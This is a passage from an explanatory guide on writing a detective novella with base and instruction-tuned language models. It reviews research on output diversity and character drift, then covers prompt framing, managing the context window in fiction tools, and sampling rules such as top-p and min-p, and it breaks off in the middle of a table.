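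The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they would in use. At each position, the base model had the assistant's answer so far in its context, and continuing an assistant's answer is easier than starting one. The remaining 8% is also about 80 tokens in a passage of 1,000, and a single different word can change what happens in a scene.

Yang and colleagues got a related result by having two models write together. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of the text, but wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped after them. The researchers conclude that the base model can already produce low-branching continuations and that post-training mainly steers it toward them.

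The procedure switches to another model exactly where the base model is least certain, so a confident word from any source might have had a similar effect. The prompts were also assistant requests and exam questions, not fiction. Still, the result is one more reason to keep phrases like "Sure, here is the next scene" out of the text, since a few such words could well be enough to narrow a base model's output.

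### Matching a pattern in the context

In long fiction, a model has to follow patterns found only in that story, such as the way a character named Pellow talks. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in-context steerability for the ability to override prior tendencies and match a new pattern given in the context. The paper distinguishes this from using examples to bring out something the model already knows. Three sample translations only show a model that the task is translation, whereas a stranger's answers to a survey contain information it couldn't have had.

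The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on tasks from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, personal preferences and draws from random distributions. Each context contained a description of the task and a series of examples from one person or source, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted the next example. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and counted only the best, which should have favoured the tuned models.

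Even so, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what tuned models train for. On free text, the tuned models had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in 2. But on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still learn from examples in general, and their weakness was specific to patterns that were new to them.

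Instruction tuning damaged the model's probabilities more than its best guesses. In one task, the model predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from up to 21 earlier examples. The tuned Gemma was almost as accurate as the base one (40.4% versus 42.1%), but its loss was much higher (4.10 versus 1.50). This means that the typical probability of the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model gave far less probability to answers other than its best guess, which matters more than accuracy to a writer who samples from the model.

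These contexts were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the models had 8 to 14 billion parameters. The results are good evidence about whether a model will pick up Pellow's manner from the first two pages, but they don't show whether it will still write that way on page forty.

Dierking and colleagues reported a causal version of the finding in October 2026. They trained copies of three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, on questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers. In one set of questions, one answer was individualist and the other collectivist. Each copy learned to favour only one side.

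After supervised fine-tuning on a small part of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to, which also happened with preference training. The same decline appeared somewhat later when the models answered in their own words.

The models were increasingly unable to tell which of two answers matched the opposing view, and most of their failures weren't refusals. Further training on that recognition task alone brought Llama 3.1 from near zero to above 90% on both recognizing and following the opposing view, while it mostly kept its new default. Dierking and colleagues caution that the prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery.

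If this carries over to fiction, a model heavily trained in courtesy might have trouble writing a spiteful clerk even on request, because it would have partly lost the ability to tell what spite sounds like. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about values, which are very different from fiction. Dierking and colleagues also made the training one-sided on purpose, while commercial post-training mixes many aims. Their "base policy" is the checkpoint from which training began. For GPT-4.1 mini, that checkpoint was already an assistant, so the experiment shows the effect of additional one-sided training and doesn't compare a base model with its tuned version.

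### Style, plans and originality

Milička and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models on whole passages. They used 67 features of grammar and vocabulary to score each continuation on six dimensions of style, such as narrative versus non-narrative, and compared it with what the human author wrote next. Because style also varies within a human text, they scaled the differences by how much two parts of the same text differ.

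In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. On average, it differed from them about as much as two parts of one human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts. Most models spelled out their references more than human authors do, who might rely on the reader to know what "here" and "later" mean. The old base model davinci-002 did very well on that dimension.

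In one comparison, the completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed mostly in their fiction on the two main dimensions, while their news and academic prose was fairly similar. But the completion version had also been trained on human preferences, so neither was a true base model.

The base models' advantage depended on the language. In Czech, neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 gave usable text, and Claude 3 Opus, an assistant model, scored best. Even in English, a dull page can score as well as a good one, because the benchmark measures how closely a continuation resembles human style on average.

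A model needs some plan to write a longer passage well. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human preferences are worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. They suggest that such models stay coherent at length by following an implicit blueprint. When they sampled many responses to the same prompt, certain phrases recurred across the samples and seemed to serve as fixed points, with the rest of the text between them.

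A blueprint would improve structure but reduce variety. If the writer asks a tuned model ten times for chapter nine, she may get ten orderly chapters that all open with fog over the harbour and close with Pellow looking out to sea. Ten continuations from a base model should differ more, but several may lose track of the story. Recurring phrases don't prove that the tuned model plans, since strong preferences at each step could also produce them. Whether or not it plans, the base model provides less structure by default, so the writer has to supply it in the text.

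*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the two kinds of model on tasks where unpredictability helps, including picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors, and creative writing. Tuned models picked 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and tended to produce more pleasant but less original writing. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

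Pleasantness suits some books, and many readers might prefer the pleasant version. The result also covers only short pieces. A novella needs an original idea only occasionally but must stay coherent throughout, so a model that is more original in short texts may not write the better book.

### Explicit requests

Base models are weakest when the prompt is simply a request. Sorensen and colleagues tested models on 22 tasks, each with many possible answers that a program could check, and sampled 100 answers per task from each model at a temperature of 1. When given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned models produced a valid answer more than 70% of the time, and the base models less than 20%.

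The tuned models repeated themselves, though. Of the valid answers from Qwen and Gemma, only about 5% were distinct, and about 30% of those from Llama. For a writer who wants a list to choose from, the better measure is the number of different valid answers among the 100. The averages over the three model families were:

| Context | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
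| Three examples, no description | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Three examples and a description | 44.2 | 20.7 |

With three examples, the base models went from well behind the tuned models to well ahead of them. Adding a description to the examples helped the base models further but did not help the tuned ones. A writer who needs twenty names for fishing boats can type three good ones and let a base model continue the list. If she needs one sensible name and has no examples, a tuned model is quicker.

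In a second test, which used only the Gemma models, people judged responses to open-ended chat requests. Given four example exchanges, the base model produced valid responses more than 40% of the time. The tuned model did so more often, but the base model's responses varied so much more that it produced a larger number of distinct, valid responses.

All these outputs were short. In a novella, a writer often wants to request one event in the middle of a scene, such as the clerk hiding the tide tables before Pellow opens the drawer. She can give a tuned model that request as an instruction. With a base model, she has to turn it into text, perhaps by typing "The clerk had moved the tables the night before, and" and sampling from there. This lets her control the exact wording, but she has to write part of every important turn in the story herself. She also has to decide what happens first, while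 a tuned model can work from a vague request.

### Characters drift in instruction-tuned models too

A writer might accept a narrower model if it kept Pellow consistent from beginning to end, but instruction tuning doesn't reliably do this. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven tuned models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

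The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Another language model scored most of the answers, and its scores agreed substantially with a human rater's on a sample of 250.

The models drifted out of character in both kinds of dialogue, and did so faster when the user kept asking for help. Their answers came to resemble the same model's answers with no character assigned, and by the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant when asked about crack cocaine.

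All the models lost some of the character, though larger models lost less. A full context window wasn't the cause, since the longest Gemma dialogue ran to 75,000 tokens in a window of 131,000, and the other models also had unused space in theirs.

Writing a novella through requests such as "now write the next scene" is probably closer to the dialogues about recipes than to the interviews. Each request is further evidence that an assistant is writing, and the model has to maintain Pellow's dry manner through several hundred of them.

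In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such changes inside the model by having tuned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 play 275 roles and recording the activations for each. The difference between the average activations for the default assistant and those for the roles gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving as its usual assistant.

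Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with writing and code, drifting only slightly. They drifted much further in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. Requests to edit or refine a text tended to keep the model in its assistant role, while requests for a particular authorial voice tended to move it out of that role.

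A fiction writer may want the model to move away from the assistant end of the axis, but the shift may not last. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, so a request for a rougher, more ironic narrator could work at first, then lose some of its effect when the next message asks for a tighter second paragraph. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma took on a theatrical, mystical style that would not suit a police procedural.

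Tuned models also tend towards their own styles when they write without a person. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. Different models' conversations started out similar, but each model's ended in its own region of a numerical map of the text, whatever the topic. A story gives a model more to follow than a debate does, but a novella written entirely by one assistant could well settle into that assistant's style.

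None of these three studies followed a base model over a long text, so they don't show which kind of model drifts less. The direction of drift is easier to predict than the amount. A tuned model drifts back to its default, which a writer can learn to recognize, while a base model's drift depends more on the text so far.

### Choices in late 2026

The choice of base models is limited. Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to the base versions of their proprietary models. Developers of open models also sometimes publish only the tuned version. Lu and colleagues found a published base model for Gemma 2 27B, but for Llama they had to use the 3.1 base model because none was published for 3.3.

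The open base models with published comparisons against their tuned versions include Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and the OLMo 2 family, all from 2024 or 2025. OLMo 2 also lets writers compare stages of post-training, because its developers released checkpoints from partway through the process. OpenAI never published the weights of the older davinci-002, so writers can use it only as long as the company offers it.

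Recent base models may have picked up some assistant habits, partly because many developers now end pretraining with a phase called mid-training. In this phase, the model trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data, which can include worked problems, questions with answers, and text from other models. It still counts as a base model because the training objective is still next-token prediction.

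It's hard to say how much this matters for fiction. Llama 3.1 may have been trained on some machine-written text, but its base version came closest to human style in the English comparison above. Another base model could have been trained on much more machine-written text.

Before starting, a writer can test whether a candidate model tends to act like an assistant. Lu and colleagues had base models complete openings such as "My job is to", which leave the speaker's identity open. The writer can sample 50 completions of that line, count how many have an AI assistant as the speaker, and repeat the test with other models. She can also give each model 500 words of her own prose that end on a character's question, and see whether the model continues the story or starts to answer the question itself. The second test matters more, because a model that describes itself as an assistant without context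 may still continue a novel well.

Some models fall between the two kinds. Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on task descriptions, each followed by many examples in random order. The training counts errors only on the examples' outputs. On the checkable tasks, the resulting models gave 36.7 distinct valid answers out of 100 with a description alone, and 49.2 with a description and three examples, ahead of both the base and the tuned models. They predicted free text from new sources about as well as their base models did in most comparisons.

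These models are weak at following precise instructions and often ignored limits such as "in five words". The researchers suspect that they work best for short outputs. Such a model could be good for boat names, first lines or ten ways for the clerk to explain his absence, but there is no evidence yet that it can write a chapter.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at the company Pageshift Entertainment describe a model trained specifically to write books. They started with about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and used language models to summarize each one scene by scene, then by chapter and as a whole. They then trained the model to work in the reverse order, starting from a request and writing the overall plan, then the detailed plans, and finally the original human text.

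This addresses a problem that a plain base model has with detective stories, since the plan could name the clerk as the killer before the first chapter exists. The model also still imitates human prose. The company claims better writing quality than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it evaluated its own product. It lists staying consistent over long contexts and following the request and the plan more closely as remaining challenges. Because most public-domain books are old, a writer should check whether Pellow's 1957 reads as if it were 1890.

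The writer can use both kinds of model. A tuned model can list the clues that the solution requires or find a contradiction between chapters two and seven, since both are explicit requests. A base model can then write the scenes by continuing her own pages. She should put the tuned model's suggestions into her own words before adding them to the manuscript.

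## Setting up and maintaining the document

To get a novella from a base model, a writer has to give it a document in which the novella comes next. A writer used to chatbots might instead type "Write a detective novella set in a Cornish fishing port in 1957." Lines like that appear in course handouts, writing forums and lists of exercises, but almost never in novels, so a base model could easily continue with a word limit and a deadline, or with a second exercise.

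The same is true of much simpler tasks. janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a Python program calling its sort function than when it was a plain request. People make mistakes when they answer such requests, but a program's output is nearly always in order.

### Title page, sample and first lines

The document for the Pellow novella could begin like this:

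> SLACK WATER
>
> A Sergeant Pellow Mystery
>
> by Margaret Tresidder
>
> First published in 1958
>
> Chapter One

Each line changes what is likely to follow.

| Line | What it makes likelier | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Title and series | A published crime novel | The stock plots of series detectives |
| Invented author | A book by one person | Few; a real author's name would bring that author's plots too |
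| "First published in 1958" | Period vocabulary and manners | Period attitudes, and scanning errors from old books |
| "Chapter One" | Story prose straight away | Without this line, a dedication or a table of contents may come next |
| Genre tags, if she adds them | The right genre and mood | Web fiction, with its author's notes and comments |

Printed novels don't carry a line such as "Tags: detective, 1950s, slow burn", but stories on fiction sites do. Some fiction services, such as NovelAI, however, expect users to supply tags to their models. *Advanced*, a help page for NovelAI's Japanese model, gives a header with the title, genre and tags in square brackets. *Blip's Beginner Guide to NovelAI* recommends a similar line that also names an author.

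A title page gives a lot of evidence about the type of document for its length. If this one is 20 times as likely to appear above a published novel as above a forum post, it adds 3 nats of evidence for the novel, as much as 300 tokens of good prose at the rate in the earlier example. But it gives little evidence about how the sentences should sound.

For that, the writer needs a sample, since base models do better with examples than with a description, at least for the short answers that Sorensen and colleagues tested. She could write 500 to 1,000 tokens in the voice she wants and use them as the start of chapter one, or present them as the last pages of the previous Pellow book. (URIAL does much the same for an assistant's voice.)

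The sample should contain the kinds of scene the book will need, such as an interrogation and a walk along the harbour. It shouldn't contain any phrase the writer wouldn't want the model to repeat throughout the book. A famous passage is a poor choice because the model may have memorized the original and continue that instead.

The last words before sampling also constrain what comes next. After "Chapter One", the next sentence could be about the weather, a corpse or Pellow's childhood. After "The pilot had been in the water since Tuesday, and Pellow", the continuation almost has to be about something Pellow did or thought. After "Pellow put the tide table on the desk and asked the clerk who had", the model can do little except finish a question about the table. The text should end on a letter or punctuation mark, because most models' tokens include the space before a word, and a trailing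 space makes ordinary words less likely.

The NovelAI help page describes how to get suggestions from the model with an unfinished line. The user types the title, then an opening bracket and the word "genre", and leaves the bracket unclosed. The model then fills in a genre that suits the title.

### Labels that a model learned in training

A title page works only as well as the model's training text happens to allow. Some developers have gone further and added labels to the training text themselves. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show why this could help with the mixture formula. With a label, the model no longer has to infer the source $c$ from the text:

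$$\sum_{c} p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\,p(c\mid x_{<t}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)$$

In the ideal case, where the model relies completely on the label, the label removes the weight $p(c\mid x_{<t})$, which a few stray sentences could otherwise shift.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. Given the words "A knife" under the Horror code, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. Under Reviews, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0. Users could add further codes to request a title or set the rating. Many of the training documents also began with their web address, so a user could specify a subject and a date by making up an address that contained them.

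The codes cover only what the developers labeled. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counts around 50 codes and found none for two of its seven test topics, military subjects and space.

Keskar and colleagues showed selected examples, but later work compared models trained with labels to models trained without them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts each document's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. To test the method, Gao, Wettig and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of ten benchmarks, such as factquizmaster.com for general knowledge. The addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and an ordinary model's from 55.7 to 55.8.

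A difference of half a point from one training run is weak evidence. The choice of web address made more difference on one test of common sense. The MeCo model scored 60.9% when given the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

For an ordinary base model, the most relevant result is that Wikipedia's address reduced toxicity in both models, though more in the MeCo model. The ordinary model had no special training with labels, but its training text probably included many pages where that address appeared near sober prose. An invented address or a bare code lacks that association. For example, the word "Horror" at the top of an ordinary base model's context could just as well be a heading in a video shop's catalogue as a genre label for the text that follows.

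Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested how much a label does by itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with labels for topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", and an ordinary model without them. Each continued 50 prompts on health and 50 on history for 64 tokens, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10. In a third condition, the researchers amplified the label by computing the scores $\ell$ for the next token with and without it and exaggerating the difference:

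$$\ell = \ell_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}}), \qquad \gamma = 1.5$$

| Subject and model | No label | Label | Amplified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, trained with labels | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Health, ordinary | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History, trained with labels | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| History, ordinary | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

Adding the label alone hardly helped the model trained for it, and that model outperformed the ordinary one only when the researchers amplified the label. Results for other labels were less consistent. With an amplified quality score, for example, the ordinary model did better on history. Too much amplification can distort the content. With $\gamma$ at 4 and a label for a fashion blog, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

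A model trained with labels can also perform worse when the prompt has none. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, some with labels identifying the grammar and some without. Given the first five tokens of an unlabeled sentence, a model trained without labels completed it correctly 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded more than 80% of the time. These token counts won't carry over to prose, but a writer whose model was trained with labels should either supply one or write a longer opening.

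Some current models are trained on labeled documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open 196-billion-parameter model, describes a readable line above each training example that gives its content type (book, paper, web page or code), language, subject area and source. A writer using the base version of such a model should copy the line's format exactly. Broad labels like "book" may be enough for her purpose. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels speed up training, but labels that don't may still help control the output. Fan and colleagues used topic labels for steering, even though those labels didn't speed up training.

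In all these models the label is still part of the text, and thousands of tokens of story can follow it. Castillo and colleagues moved the label to a separate input. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives a set of features describing each coming stretch of about 256 tokens, and the story text can't alter them. If the user specifies nothing, the model predicts the next features itself. A writer could in principle change the features from scene to scene, but the researchers trained the model mainly on educational web pages, so it may not write good fiction.

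### When the story outgrows the window

The model's 8,000-token window holds at most two-fifths of the finished novella. According to NovelAI's glossary, the software fills the window by starting at the current end of the story and working backwards.

Fiction tools have extra fields for text that the writer wants to keep in the model's context. "Memory" usually goes at the top of the context. An "author's note" is a short text that the software places a few lines above the end. "World info", which NovelAI calls a lorebook, is a set of entries about people and places, each inserted only when one of its keywords appears in the recent story. According to NovelAI's *Advanced Settings*, the software adds the parts one at a time, in an order the user can set, and then displays the result with each part in its own colour.

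Here is one way to divide the window for the Pellow novella, from top to bottom:

| Part of the context | Field | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Title page | Memory | 80 |
| List of characters, with facts about each | World info | 450 |
| Opening pages, word for word | Memory | 700 |
| The story so far | Memory | 900 |
| Recent story, word for word | Story text | 5,700 |
| Short note, a few lines above the end | Author's note | 50 |
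| Room for the next passage | None | 120 |
| Total | | 8,000 |

The writer needs no summary until the story reaches 7,300 tokens, at about passage 73. Until then, the whole story fits in the context window with the title page, the characters, the note and the next passage, which together take 700 tokens. By the end of the book, the opening pages and the recent story cover 6,400 of the 20,000 tokens. The summary has to cover the other 13,600 at a compression of about 15 to 1, which leaves roughly 40 words for a 600-word scene.

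She should keep text word for word when the wording matters. This includes the opening pages, which establish the voice, and the recent pages, which contain the current scene. In a detective story, the wording of some sentences from the middle matters too. If Pellow is going to quote the clerk's alibi back to him in chapter nine, the clerk's exact words belong in his entry in the character list. She can summarize events whose wording doesn't matter and cut those that nothing later depends on.

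The added parts should also look as if they belong in the book. Many detective novels of the period open with a list of characters, and magazine serials often started each instalment with "The story so far". A recap under that heading makes the text look like a familiar kind of document, in which full scenes follow a summary. The recap should use the narrator's voice and tense: "Pellow saw the clerk on the Thursday. He said the tide tables had been in the drawer all week. The drawer had a lock, and he had no key."

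The killer's name is harder to place because a list of characters would never reveal it. But a reissued novel sometimes has an introduction that discusses the solution and warns new readers to skip it. The writer could put 100 tokens of such an introduction above chapter one and cut 100 tokens of the recent story to make room. It is not known whether a base model would then write eight chapters without revealing that the clerk is the killer.

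Keywords fail in predictable ways. NovelAI searches at most the last 10,000 characters of the story, or about 2,900 tokens, and leaves out an entry if its keyword doesn't appear there. If the pilot's only keyword is "pilot" and the constable talks about "the drowned man", the software leaves out the pilot's entry, which mentions low tide. It also can't match a name that the model hasn't written yet, so the model writes the first sentence about a returning character without that character's facts. The writer should therefore switch on the clerk's entry by hand for a scene with him.

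Too many matches also cause problems. According to *What SillyTavern "world lorebooks" actually do*, an unofficial guide to another fiction and role-play tool, all the entries share a token limit, and the software may skip those that don't fit. NovelAI lets users reserve tokens for an entry. The entry on the low tide should get reserved tokens before the one on the pub's opening hours.

Characters can also bring a fact back into the recent text by repeating it in dialogue, without a special field. Fictional detectives regularly go over the case with a colleague, so Pellow can remind the constable every few chapters that the pilot drowned at low tide. The reminder is in the book's voice and doesn't have to be removed later.

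### Reminders against drift

A character's facts are easier to restore than its way of behaving. The best evidence on reminding a model how a character behaves comes from instruction-tuned models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, and the student spoke half of them. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

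Some conversations had no reminder. In others, the student's model received either its full description again or a two-sentence reminder to stick to it. These came on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved by more than about 4 points. In a last group, another model compared the recent turns with the early ones and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed. Every reminder stayed in the transcript for only one reply.

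| Reminder | First score | Last score | Cut in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than following a schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. The comparison somewhat favours the specific instructions, because the model that wrote them could see the list of symptoms the raters used. These instructions also came with more information about the recent conversation, and the researchers never tested them on a fixed schedule.

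Using more full descriptions barely reduced the drift. The score fell by about 12.7 points over the conversation in separate runs with five full descriptions, compared with 13.1 with three. The figures for single steps suggest a larger effect, since the score rose by 0.8 points on average when a full description came between two ratings and fell by 5.2 when none did. A reminder may mostly reverse the drop since the last one, in which case an extra reminder would add little.

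For the novella, this suggests checking Pellow at regular intervals, perhaps at the end of each scene, and correcting whatever has changed instead of repeating her whole description. The corrections in the study were instructions, but a base model needs them as story text. If Pellow has started to interrupt people, the writer can begin the next exchange with "Pellow let him finish, and then let the silence go on a little longer." Unlike the study's reminders, that sentence stays in the text and continues to serve as an example.

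Leins and colleagues didn't vary where the reminder appeared. According to the SillyTavern guide, entries lower in the context often have more influence on the next reply, but the guide gives no measurements. The training labels described above all appeared at the top of short sequences, which were 256 or 512 tokens long in CTRL and 4,096 in Fan and colleagues' work. A writer giving a base model 8,000 tokens of fiction has to test positions herself, using the earlier check on the word "low".

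### Leaks and changes of style

A base model treats notes meant only for it as part of the text to continue. If "[Pellow is patient in this scene]" appears just above the end of the text, the model may write another bracketed note. NovelAI has a setting that stops its models from opening a square bracket, which prevents the most obvious leaks, but the narrator may still remark that Pellow was patient. Blip tells beginners to ignore the author's note and calls it "a trap".

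Subtler leaks are more likely when a note is always present, because any word in the context becomes slightly more likely to appear again. The writer can reduce them by writing the note in words she wouldn't mind finding in the book and by removing it once it is no longer needed. She should also keep the manuscript in a separate file from the assembled context, because otherwise a note may end up in the recent story, where it looks like the narrator wrote it.

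Summaries can speed up the pace of the generated prose. A recap covers a day in two sentences, and a model given a page of recap may cover the next interrogation just as briefly. In the budget above, the summary is 11% of the text the model receives, and 5,700 tokens of full scenes follow it. If she cut the recent story to 2,600 tokens and gave the freed space to the summary, half the context would be summary. A summary from an instruction-tuned model may also contain lines like "tensions rise as secrets come to light", so she should rewrite it before using it.

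The writer also has to check the summary against the manuscript. Once chapter three has left the context window, the summary is the model's only record of it. If the summary wrongly says that the clerk has a key to the drawer, the model will write the rest of the book as if he has one.

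## Choosing sampling settings

Once the document is ready, the writer chooses how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose the text ends with "Pellow put the tide table on the". The model gives most of the probability to a few words such as "desk" and "counter", and spreads the rest over thousands of tokens that make little sense there. Each is very unlikely, but there are so many that one can turn up several times a page.

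### Temperature and truncation

A model's raw output is a score for every token, called a logit. Temperature, $T$, divides each logit $\ell_i$ before the software turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly, but unlikely tokens remain possible.

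Truncation removes some tokens completely and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. The rules differ in where they cut.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | What it assumes about unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable | The number of good choices is about the same at every step |
| Top-p | The smallest set, counting from the top, with $\sum p_i \ge P$ | The last $1-P$ of the probability is unreliable, however many tokens share it |
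| Min-p | Every token with $p_i \ge m\,p_{\max}$ | A token is bad if it is much less likely than the best one |
| Locally typical | The smallest set with $\sum p_i \ge \tau$, counting from the lowest $\lvert -\log p_i - H\rvert$ | A token can be too predictable as well as too surprising |
| Mirostat | Every token with $-\log p_i \le \mu$ | The right cutoff depends on how surprising the recent text was |
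| Top-nσ | Every token with $\ell_i \ge \ell_{\max} - n\sigma$ | Bad tokens have similar low scores, and good ones stand out from them |

Here $H$ is the entropy of the distribution at the current step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary. The Mirostat row describes the simpler of its two versions. The user sets a target $s$ for the average surprise, meaning the negative log probability of the drawn tokens, and the software moves the cutoff after each draw:

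$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\left(-\log p_{\text{drawn}} - s\right)$$

For example, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a run of predictable words slowly raises the cutoff and allows rarer tokens, while a surprising word lowers it.

### The same settings on two distributions

In an invented distribution for the word after "on the", five tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, and 800 tail tokens have 0.0001 each, or 8% in total. In a flatter invented distribution, for the word after "The constable was a man named", 100 surnames have a probability of 0.0092 each, and the tail is the same.

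| Setting | Peaked: tokens kept | Peaked: tail tokens per 1,000 draws | Flat: tokens kept | Flat: tail tokens per 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 805 | 80 | 900 | 80 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 805 | 12 | 900 | 27 |
| Top-k 40 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 305 | 32 | 400 | 32 |
| Min-p 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Locally typical 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
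| Mirostat, cutoff at 4 nats | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-nσ with n = 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.8 cuts the tail's probability from 8% to about 1.2% in the peaked case. If every step had this distribution, 71% of 100-token passages would still contain at least one tail token.

Top-k 40 works badly for both distributions. It keeps 35 tail tokens after "on the", where only five tokens are good choices, and it excludes 60 good surnames for the constable.

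Top-p adapts to the number of good choices, but a small change in the setting can have a large effect. Suppose the five most likely tokens hold 92% of the probability and the next 300 hold another 3%. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the first five, but raising it to 0.95 adds the other 300.

Min-p 0.15 removes every token whose probability is below 15% of the top token's, so the cutoff here is 0.06. That removes the fifth token, which is a good word, while a min-p of 0.05 would keep it. At 0.01, min-p still removes the whole tail in the peaked case, but the cutoff for surnames falls to 0.000092, which lets all 800 tail tokens back in.

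Locally typical sampling gives the same result as top-p at 0.9 but behaves differently at low settings. At 0.4, it keeps the tokens at 0.15, 0.08 and 0.25 and drops the likeliest one. The entropy of the peaked distribution is 2.07 nats, and the top token, with a surprise of 0.92, is too predictable. (A newer rule, XTC, does this on purpose. When several tokens are above a threshold, it sometimes removes all of them except the least likely.)

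The Mirostat row assumes a target of 2 nats and a cutoff that starts at twice that, or 4 nats. Every surname has a surprise of 4.7 nats, so the cutoff excludes them all and the software falls back on the most likely one. In predictable prose, the cutoff can instead rise too high. After 49 consecutive draws like the top token in the peaked case, it is high enough to admit the whole tail.

*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) compared sampling rules on GPT-2 XL, a base model. Mirostat scored only 0.69 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, while top-k, top-p and locally typical sampling scored 0.92 to 0.95. But Mirostat picked the model's most likely token 87% of the time, so its target surprise was probably set too low for a fair comparison.

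### The first evidence for cutting the tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens under a range of settings. They argued that good settings should produce text with about the same perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to the model) as human text. They also counted passages that ended in a loop and computed HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when machine text is harder to tell from human text.

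| Setting | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% | |
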